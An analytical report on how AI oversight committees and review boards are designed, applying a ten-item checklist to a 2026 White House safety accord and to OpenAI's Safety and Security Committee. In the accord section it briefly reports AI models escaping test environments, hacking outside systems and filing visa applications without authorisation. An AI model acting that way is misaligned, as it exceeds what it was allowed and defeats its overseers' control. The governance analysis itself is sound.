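# Oversight Committees and Review Boards for AI Systems: From Written Requirements to Working Institutions

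## What a governance requirement leaves to be decided

An AI oversight committee reviews an organisation's AI systems, or its research on them, and then gives advice or makes a decision. Technology companies, hospitals, banks, universities, police forces and government agencies run such committees under names such as ethics board, review board, safety committee and governance board. Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Ronald Sandler, John Basl and Steven Tiell, 2019) traces the model to medical research. After scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis studies, in which researchers misled the people they were studying, US regulators required an institutional review board (IRB) to approve federally funded research on human subjects before it started.

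Laws, voluntary accords and company policies now often call for some form of AI oversight, and many state this requirement in a sentence or two. Someone still has to decide who sits on the oversight committee, which systems it reviews, what it may do about them, and what happens when an executive disagrees.

### From principle to record

The requirement "an independent committee shall oversee AI" rests on a principle, perhaps that AI should be accountable to the people it affects. The principle alone doesn't imply a committee, since a company could try to honour it with a complaints office. The requirement settles that there must be a group of people, but nearly every word in it leaves something further to decide.

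"Independent" is the hardest word to define. A committee is fully independent when the people it reviews don't control its members' appointment, removal or pay, or its access to information, but it can be free of some of these controls and not others. Three outside professors aren't independent if the chief executive picks them, pays them and can dismiss them. "Oversee" can mean anything from reading a report once a year to halting a launch. "AI" could include every spam filter or only the company's newest model. "Shall" sets no deadline and no penalty.

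A charter, the document that sets a committee's purpose, members, powers and procedure, answers some of this. Suppose it gives seven members the power to approve any high-risk system before release. The remaining questions are smaller and more practical, such as whether the project team or the committee classifies a system as high-risk, what the team must hand over, how long the members have, and what happens if four of the seven are travelling. Written procedure settles those points. Only a record that the committee met, reviewed cases, and changed or stopped something can show whether anyone follows the procedure, and even a full record doesn't prove that the decisions were good.

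None of these steps follows mechanically from the one before. The Northeastern University guide gives an example from medicine. Doctors value a patient's autonomy, and the principle of informed consent comes from that value. But consent requires information, understanding and free choice, and hospital committees have had to work out how much information is enough and when a doctor's advice becomes pressure. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent unless the patient has left a valid instruction to the contrary. That exception can't be derived from the words "informed consent" alone, so the committees had to return to the underlying value and debate what it required. AI committees face the same work with a principle like "explainability", but have far fewer precedents.

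### Oversight by a committee and oversight by a person

In AI policy, "human oversight" can also mean a person who watches a system's outputs and can correct them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of government policy in 135 countries, treats human oversight as its own policy topic and counts oversight bodies separately. One law it describes, Ethiopia's 2024 data protection proclamation, gives people the right to ask for human intervention when a decision about them was wholly automated.

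In a welfare office that uses a model to assess claims, a caseworker can reverse a wrongful refusal but can't withdraw the model. A committee can withdraw the model, or demand changes before the office starts using it, but will probably never see the individual refusal. An organisation can have either kind of oversight without the other, and a requirement for "human oversight" doesn't necessarily call for a committee.

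### Four kinds of body

The word "board" causes a lot of confusion. A company's board of directors is its highest authority and can dismiss the chief executive, while an "ethics board" may have no authority over anyone.

Many AI oversight committees are advisory, so the organisation is free to reject their conclusions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Google shut it down one week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members.

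An internal review board consists of employees who examine particular projects, often before release. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee seems to be one, and it played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. Such a board resembles an IRB in form, though an IRB's purpose is to protect study participants.

A board committee has authority because its members are directors, who can replace executives or block a partnership. But non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

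The outside auditor is a firm or research group that examines a system, or the company's governance, and reports what it finds. It is not a committee and has no vote. Schuett lists three drawbacks: auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit usually covers only one point in time. Any of the four could pass for "independent oversight" under a loosely worded requirement.

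### The three lines of defence

Risk managers have a standard scheme for organising such roles, called the three lines of defence. The best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage its risks. At an AI developer, these are research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or product development. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who support the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third is internal audit, a unit inside the company that checks the work of the other two and answers to the board of directors. All three lines operate at the same time, rather than as stages that a project passes in turn.

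*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes the second line from the third by what each reports to the board. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board should trust that assessment.

For that to work, internal audit has to stay out of management. The IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, and that internal auditors protect their independence by taking no management decisions and declining to vouch for work they recently ran. Schuett suggests that an ethics board could take on third-line duties if it is independent of management. But a committee that approves or blocks releases is taking management decisions, so under the IIA's rule it can't also audit those decisions, and someone else has to. In July 2026 the IIA replaced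 its earlier paper with a new *Statement of Position* that addresses boards of directors first. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk, although it is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, which he cites, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. The nearest evidence on effectiveness concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics add that several layers of control can leave nobody feeling responsible, and that the second line may not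 realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show. In 2022 Schuett could find no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted the scheme, though the big companies seemed to have internal audit departments.

### Five design choices

The three lines show where a committee might sit, but not how to build one. The most detailed guide to building one is the paper by Schuett and colleagues, which divides the task into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

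An ethics board could have one or more of six responsibilities. It could advise the directors on strategy, oversee the release of models and research, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The paper describes release as one of the most important points at which to intervene, and it is the natural point to hold a project until the review is over. If the board helps with risk assessments, other teams may do their own checks less carefully because they count on the board to catch mistakes. Advising the directors does little if they care mainly about profit. The paper describes the whistleblower role as very promising but warns that a board could easily make matters worse for the person who comes forward.

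The choice of legal structure is mostly a trade-off between independence and knowledge of the company. An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, which can make its decisions binding. It is harder for management to pressure, and it could serve several companies. But few companies will want to bind themselves this way, and outsiders take longer to learn how a company works. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can disband it at will, and members who push for unwelcome measures have less protection from reprisals. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, shows how elaborate the external form can become. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and the company contracts with the board's members.

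The first appointments are the most important membership decision, as Google's council showed. Schuett and colleagues favour having a special formation committee choose the first members and the board choose later ones, so that the company cannot gradually reshape the board. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of the member's decisions. When they wrote, Meta's board had 22 members and Microsoft's committee had 20. A large board can take more cases and hold a wider range of views, while a small one agrees more easily but suffers more from a single conflict of interest. Full-time members would understand the company better, but they are expensive and hard to find.

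A board's decision-making rules determine how many votes a decision needs and whether the board can act at all. On a ten-member board, a majority of all members is six votes, but if the rule counts only those present and seven turn up, four are enough. If the quorum (the minimum number who must take part) is too high, the board will be unable to act, and a board that can meet only when the company asks it to will be useless in an emergency.

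Someone must also decide whether the board's decisions are binding. Even a contract cannot force a company to obey, because the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. The contract may also let the company's directors override the ethics board, for instance if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's. The others had to rely on publicity, the threat of resignation, and pressure from employees or shareholders.

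The paper covers resources last, but problems with them can undermine every earlier design choice. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so the paper favors an arrangement like Meta's, where a trust receives several years of funding in advance. Information is a subtler problem, because a company can withhold a document, send it late, or bury the important page in a long file, whether or not it means to. The paper recommends cross-checking several sources, of which internal audit and outside auditors are the least biased.

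All of this is reasoned judgement. The authors tested none of the options against outcomes, and they say that no single design fits every company. Much of their detail also comes from Meta's board, which decides about posts, not about whether to release an AI system. Their list is better used to identify the questions a company has to decide than to answer them.

### A checklist of ten items

Schuett and colleagues wrote for a company that is designing a board. A reader who wants to judge an existing committee from outside also needs four questions from the Northeastern University guide: who must consult the committee, at what point in a project, how long a review may take, and how the committee itself is evaluated. Together, the two works yield ten items.

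| Item | What it settles | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The systems and questions the committee is responsible for | A team can argue that its system is somebody else's business. |
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses members, for how long, and on what grounds they lose their seats | Management can replace a member who keeps voting the wrong way. |
| Membership and conflicts of interest | What expertise the committee needs, and who must step aside from a case | Members wave through work that they can't follow, or that they helped to build. |
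| Trigger | The condition that obliges someone to bring a system to the committee | The committee sees only the projects that teams choose to show it. |
| Access to information | Which documents, people and systems members can reach | Members judge a project by the summary its own team wrote. |
| Procedure | Quorum, deadlines and voting rules | A launch date arrives while the committee is still looking for a day to meet. |
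| Decision right | Whether the committee may advise, approve, attach conditions, delay or stop | Members think they are deciding, managers think they are hearing advice, and nobody notices until the two disagree. |
| Escalation and override | Where an unresolved issue goes, and who may decide against the committee | An executive can overrule the committee in a conversation that leaves no trace. |
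| Resources | Money, staff and members' time | Reviews shrink to whatever unpaid members can read the night before. |
| Records | What the committee writes down, and who may see it | No outsider can tell a committee that works from one that has never met. |

These items depend on each other. A veto has little effect unless a trigger obliges someone to submit the system, and managers can undermine even a good trigger if they can grant waivers (written permission not to meet a requirement in a particular case) without telling the committee. The trigger needs particular scrutiny because it is so easy to leave vague. The Northeastern guide suggests tying it to things a team can't easily argue about, such as facial recognition, data about minors, or automated decisions on who qualifies for a benefit or a loan. A single member can then quickly review low-risk cases and refer them to the full committee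 if needed.

Records can also include tests of the committee itself. The guide proposes letting outsiders observe meetings, asking experts to evaluate past decisions, and submitting test cases to see how the committee handles them.

### Three kinds of gap

A gap analysis compares each item in a requirement with what exists and is in use. It can reveal three different problems. The law or policy may call for an oversight body that nobody has created. A body may exist but lack a power or procedure it needs, such as a trigger or a way to obtain documents. Or a committee may have the power on paper, but there is no record that it has ever used it.

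Schuett describes much the same failures in company risk management, where a risk may have no owner, an owner without the expertise, information or time to handle it, or a control that seems adequate as written but does nothing in practice. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, object to how organisations usually approach the gap between principles and practice, arguing that the tension behind it needs constant management. A missing body needs a founding decision and a weak one needs an amendment to its charter, but no amendment will help a committee that already has the powers and doesn't use them.

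A missing record is also the hardest of the three to interpret. The committee may never have met, or it may have met every month and published nothing. Meta's Oversight Board circulates minutes to its members within a week of a meeting but does not release them publicly. A committee may also have stopped nothing because teams fix their projects before submitting them. "No record of use" therefore describes only the evidence available to outsiders, and the committee may be able to fill the gap by opening its files.

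Governments often commit to responsible AI without setting up institutions to oversee it. Adams and colleagues found that 128 of 135 governments showed some form of commitment to responsible AI between November 2023 and September 2025. Where a framework was in force on a given topic, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. Of the 104 countries with an active framework, 70 had training courses and workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

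Even the 55% is generous, because the researchers counted any corresponding government action as implementation, including a workshop. But they relied on public evidence, so they may have missed bodies that operate quietly. Their figures are most reliable for the first kind of gap, where no body exists. A count of oversight bodies can't show whether any of the 28 has the power to stop a project or has ever stopped one.

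## The White House accord of 2026: four layers of control for AI developers

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent recent requirement for AI oversight in the United States. The one-page voluntary agreement covers how developers should control frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, and the top layer is a committee of the board of directors.

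The signing followed a run of incidents in which AI models accessed computer systems they weren't supposed to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

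Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI. SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired xAI in early 2026, so the White House presumably now uses the parent company's name, and there are still six signatories. The change matters for the fourth layer because it affects which company's directors are responsible. A committee of SpaceX's board would answer to a company that also builds rockets and satellites.

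### The four layers

The first layer is the controls themselves. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the accord's text as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Monitoring during training is a strength because a company could catch a problem months before release. But the accord sets no threshold at which anyone must act on a worrying result.

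For the second layer, the company must "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. This combines checking with repairing, which the three lines of defence keep separate. A team that does both will eventually check its own repairs. A company can avoid this by splitting the team, but the accord does not require it to.

"Empower" is also the only word about the team's authority. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By that account, OpenAI already had staff who noticed the problem but lacked the power to make executives act.

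In the third layer, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. This test is weaker than it sounds because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter catches them, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended.

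The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It must oversee the other three layers, receive their reports, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. On paper, this committee is better placed than most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues describe, because its members are directors. The teams that run the controls, the internal auditors and the external auditors also report to it separately, so it is harder for any one of them to keep bad news from the board.

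The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments from the White House's statement.

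| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a roadmap for its technical safety controls, with dates | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

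When Stan's report appeared on 6 December, none of these dates had arrived, so there was no record by which to judge the dated commitments. The dates do make the accord much easier to check. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that still has none will have missed a deadline.

The order of the dates is odd, though, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check against. The auditor might spend January helping to write them, but it would then be auditing its own work. The board committee's first meeting could also come too early to be of much use, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing and the directors may have only plans to review.

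The December statement also changes some of the accord's wording. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like the everyday work of the first layer. That may just be loose drafting, as the White House published the statement on social media. The change to the fourth layer looks more deliberate, because the companies committed to having their internal standards in place but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

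### The accord against the checklist

The table below applies the ten-item checklist to the board committee, using the accord and the December dates together.

| Item | What the two texts settle |
|---|---|
| Remit | Controls on frontier models, in training and deployment, with no test for which models count as frontier |
| Appointment and removal | Only that the committee must be "independent" |
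| Membership and conflicts of interest | Members must be directors; no rules on expertise or on stepping aside |
| Trigger | None; reports go to the committee, but no event obliges anyone to bring it a model |
| Access to information | Reports from the control teams and the auditors, with no stated right to see documents or question staff |
| Procedure | One meeting, as an aim, by 31 January 2027 |
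| Decision right | A duty to ensure that the company fixes problems, with no stated power to delay or stop a model |
| Escalation and override | A route up to the committee, but no rule for when executives or the full board disagree with it |
| Resources | Nothing |
| Records | A public roadmap for the controls; no duty to publish minutes or audit reports |

Most of these gaps would be normal in a one-page agreement if each company then wrote a charter to fill them. A few could determine whether the committee is worth having.

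The most specific criticism of the accord concerns auditors' qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent review of auditors' work. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably profit from such rules, but readers can confirm that the third layer lacks these definitions.

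Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from professional auditors, who know how to test a company's governance and evidence. The accord's wording is "auditor or evaluator", so a company can hire only one kind and leave the other's work undone. Either kind would need enough access to reach a sound conclusion, but the accord gives outsiders no right to see a model or its test results, or to speak to the staff who built it.

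"Independent" is just as vague when it describes directors. US stock exchanges define an independent director of a listed company chiefly as someone who doesn't work for the company or take significant payments from it, and a signatory could quickly adopt that definition. It would exclude the chief executive but not necessarily an old friend of the founder, and it wouldn't necessarily protect a director whose seat depends on a founder with most of the votes. OpenAI could perhaps nominate its existing Safety and Security Committee, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits outside the board and wouldn't qualify on its own.

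The accord's largest gap is that it doesn't give the committee the power to stop anything. Suppose an auditor tells the committee, a week before the release of a new model, that the company's monitoring misses a whole class of attempts to break out of the test environment. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord contains no gate, a point that a project can't pass until a review is finished. Unless the company's own rules let the committee delay a release, the model could go out on schedule while engineers work on the fix. The directors could take the matter to the full board, which might side with them or keep the launch date.

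Outsiders might never learn about any of this, because the auditors' reports go to the board committee. The accord doesn't require the company to share them with the government, its customers or the public.

### What follows a breach

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump described the accord as "morally binding." A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a public promise to the president. That may well embarrass the company, but the accord sets no penalty.

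The task force could still put pressure on a company, and it has already acted on incidents. Its first "action" came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October it had formally adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

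However, an incident is easier to act on than a weak committee. A government department notices when a model files visa applications, but if a board committee meets once, for twenty minutes, and asks no questions, the task force will find out only if somebody tells it. The administration also isn't a disinterested enforcer. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to federal records cited by The Straits Times.

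### What the companies had already promised

Whether the accord is an advance depends partly on what its signatories had already committed to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) measured those earlier commitments. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024, including all six of the accord's signatories, with Google represented by its AI division, Google DeepMind.

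The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 25% if the framework partially addresses it with sparse detail, and 75% if the framework addresses it well. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The group most relevant to oversight committees is risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks and what the company discloses.

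| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Naver (not a signatory) | 10% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

Even the leading companies score only about a third overall. Naver, a South Korean internet company with one of the lowest overall scores, beats Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on governance, so a large research budget evidently doesn't guarantee a clear account of who is in charge. A company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75%. Each of these provisions already appears in a competitor's published commitments, so it's hard to argue that better commitments are impractical.

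The detailed findings overlap with the accord's layers. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Many frameworks left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto on important steps such as pausing development.

These scores rate documents, so a company can do well with a fine policy that it ignores, or badly with a thin policy despite good habits. One example of poor follow-through in the paper is xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scoring also involves judgement and the benchmark is deliberately demanding, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks.

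Some of this is out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Under the accord, all six signatories, including those whose frameworks included little on governance, have since promised internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. That is progress, but the new promises are thin in the same way as the old ones. On the study's scale, most of the four layers would probably earn about 25%.

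The frameworks have one advantage over the accord, which is voluntary. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company that copied its accord commitments into its framework might make them enforceable, at least in California.

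### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Some of the missing definitions could come from the industry. A few days before the signing, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were planning their own safety standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies modelled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

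Its standards would reportedly cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors earn certification. Certification could address much of Desai's complaint if it covered conflicts of interest as well as skill. Common testing standards would help with the "as intended" problem, because auditors could compare a company's controls with something other than the company's own plans. Incident standards could specify what companies must report and how quickly.

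As described so far, the authority wouldn't decide who counts as an independent director or whether a board committee can stop a release. The reports also don't list Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX among its founders, so half of the accord's signatories might stay outside the authority.

The plan is also weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies' body would have no government oversight, and nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

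### The dispute over voluntary commitments

The best argument for the accord is its speed. Six of the most important AI developers are supposed to have internal teams and outside auditors in place three months after the signing. Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers the principles in an earlier congressional AI report already "rendered obsolete" by technical progress. If the companies meet their deadlines, even a weak agreement that takes effect in January could do more good than waiting for a strong law that never passes.

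Supporters can also argue that voluntary rules are easier to change. A law that prescribed particular safety tests might be out of date before regulators finished writing the guidance, whereas a company can revise its controls with every new model. This argument is persuasive for the technical layers but much less so for the board committee, because advances in AI don't make it harder to specify which directors are independent, how many must attend, or whether they can delay a launch. Companies have written such rules for their audit committees for decades.

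Trump gave a different reason for self-policing, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If that's true, it is a problem for the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models.

The accord could also inform a later law, since companies that have already tried the four layers could show legislators which parts work. But the people involved disagree about whether anything more is coming. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a declaration that the job is done.

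Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The texts support this criticism, because the auditor checks controls against the company's intentions and the standards due in January are "minimum internal standards". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

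AI developers may face some liability even without a new AI law. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its draft prospectus for investors. This threat gives directors a selfish reason to take the fourth layer seriously. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a court that awards compensation for one failed release won't necessarily give anyone the authority to stop the next one.

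## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, one of the accord's six signatories, already has a committee of directors with written authority to stop a release. It is less clear whether directors can use such authority against a determined chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days.

At that time a non-profit controlled all of OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. They did so on 17 November, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed Altman soon left the board. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern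 about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors involved, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost the dispute because the company depended on its staff and investors, who could leave even though they had no vote.

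Holding back one model for three weeks would alarm employees and investors much less than dismissing a popular chief executive did in 2023, and some employees might be relieved. The 2023 episode is more relevant to what would happen if the chief executive ignored a halt and the directors had to consider a dismissal again.

The question came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review. Schizer, testifying on the assumption that this was true, said that a board couldn't accept such conduct. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict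 sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Even if the claim about GPT-4 Turbo is true, dismissal is a drastic response to one skipped review, and a committee that can hold back a single model gives directors a more limited option.

### From a board resolution to an agreement with two states

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman and senior employees such as the chief scientist and the head of security, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and OpenAI made it an independent board committee.

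Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. The Decoder named three other members: Quora head Adam D'Angelo, retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that senior managers would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, and that it could delay a launch over safety concerns.

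These powers came from a resolution that the non-profit's board passed on 15 September 2024, and the same board could presumably have repealed it. The powers became much harder to remove because OpenAI wanted to reorganise. Its first proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the commercial business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

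The two states dropped their objections in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

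### The powers in the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fullest public statement of what the committee may do. The committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company, and it oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require measures that reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The members can therefore hold back a model they don't trust without showing that anyone broke a rule.

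The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The details are in a contract between the company and the foundation. OpenAI must give the attorney general a copy but hasn't published the contract, and the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell what the approval right covers. The campaign also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

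On safety and security matters, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. Few directors work under such a rule, and it removes the most obvious reason to approve a risky product.

The chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. Within a year of the reorganisation, at least one more director had to serve on the foundation's board alone. The others may sit on both boards if they take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training,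 which is slightly odd because it covers when to put the foundation first.

The committee is also harder to weaken quietly than an ordinary internal ethics board. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The memorandum gives much less detail about procedure. It doesn't specify who chooses the committee's members or can remove them, how many members must vote for a halt, or what event requires the company to bring a model to the committee.

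Critics still consider the whole arrangement weaker than the old one. Not For Private Gain compares the two structures and describes the non-profit's earlier control as "management-level". Apart from its power over who sits on the company's board, the foundation now has such control only over safety and security decisions.

### How a release decision works

The rules for an ordinary release are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks. The current version dates from April 2025, six months before the agreements with the states. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, it was still classifying models under the existing version.

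A decision goes through four steps:

1. **Testing.** OpenAI measures what the model can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development.
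2. **Recommendation.** The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, considers the results and recommends what safeguards the model needs.
3. **Decision.** OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. In practice this means the chief executive or someone he designates, as Stokel-Walker reports.
4. **Oversight.** The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can intervene.

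The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Its members are also senior employees, so they may be arguing against the head of their own company.

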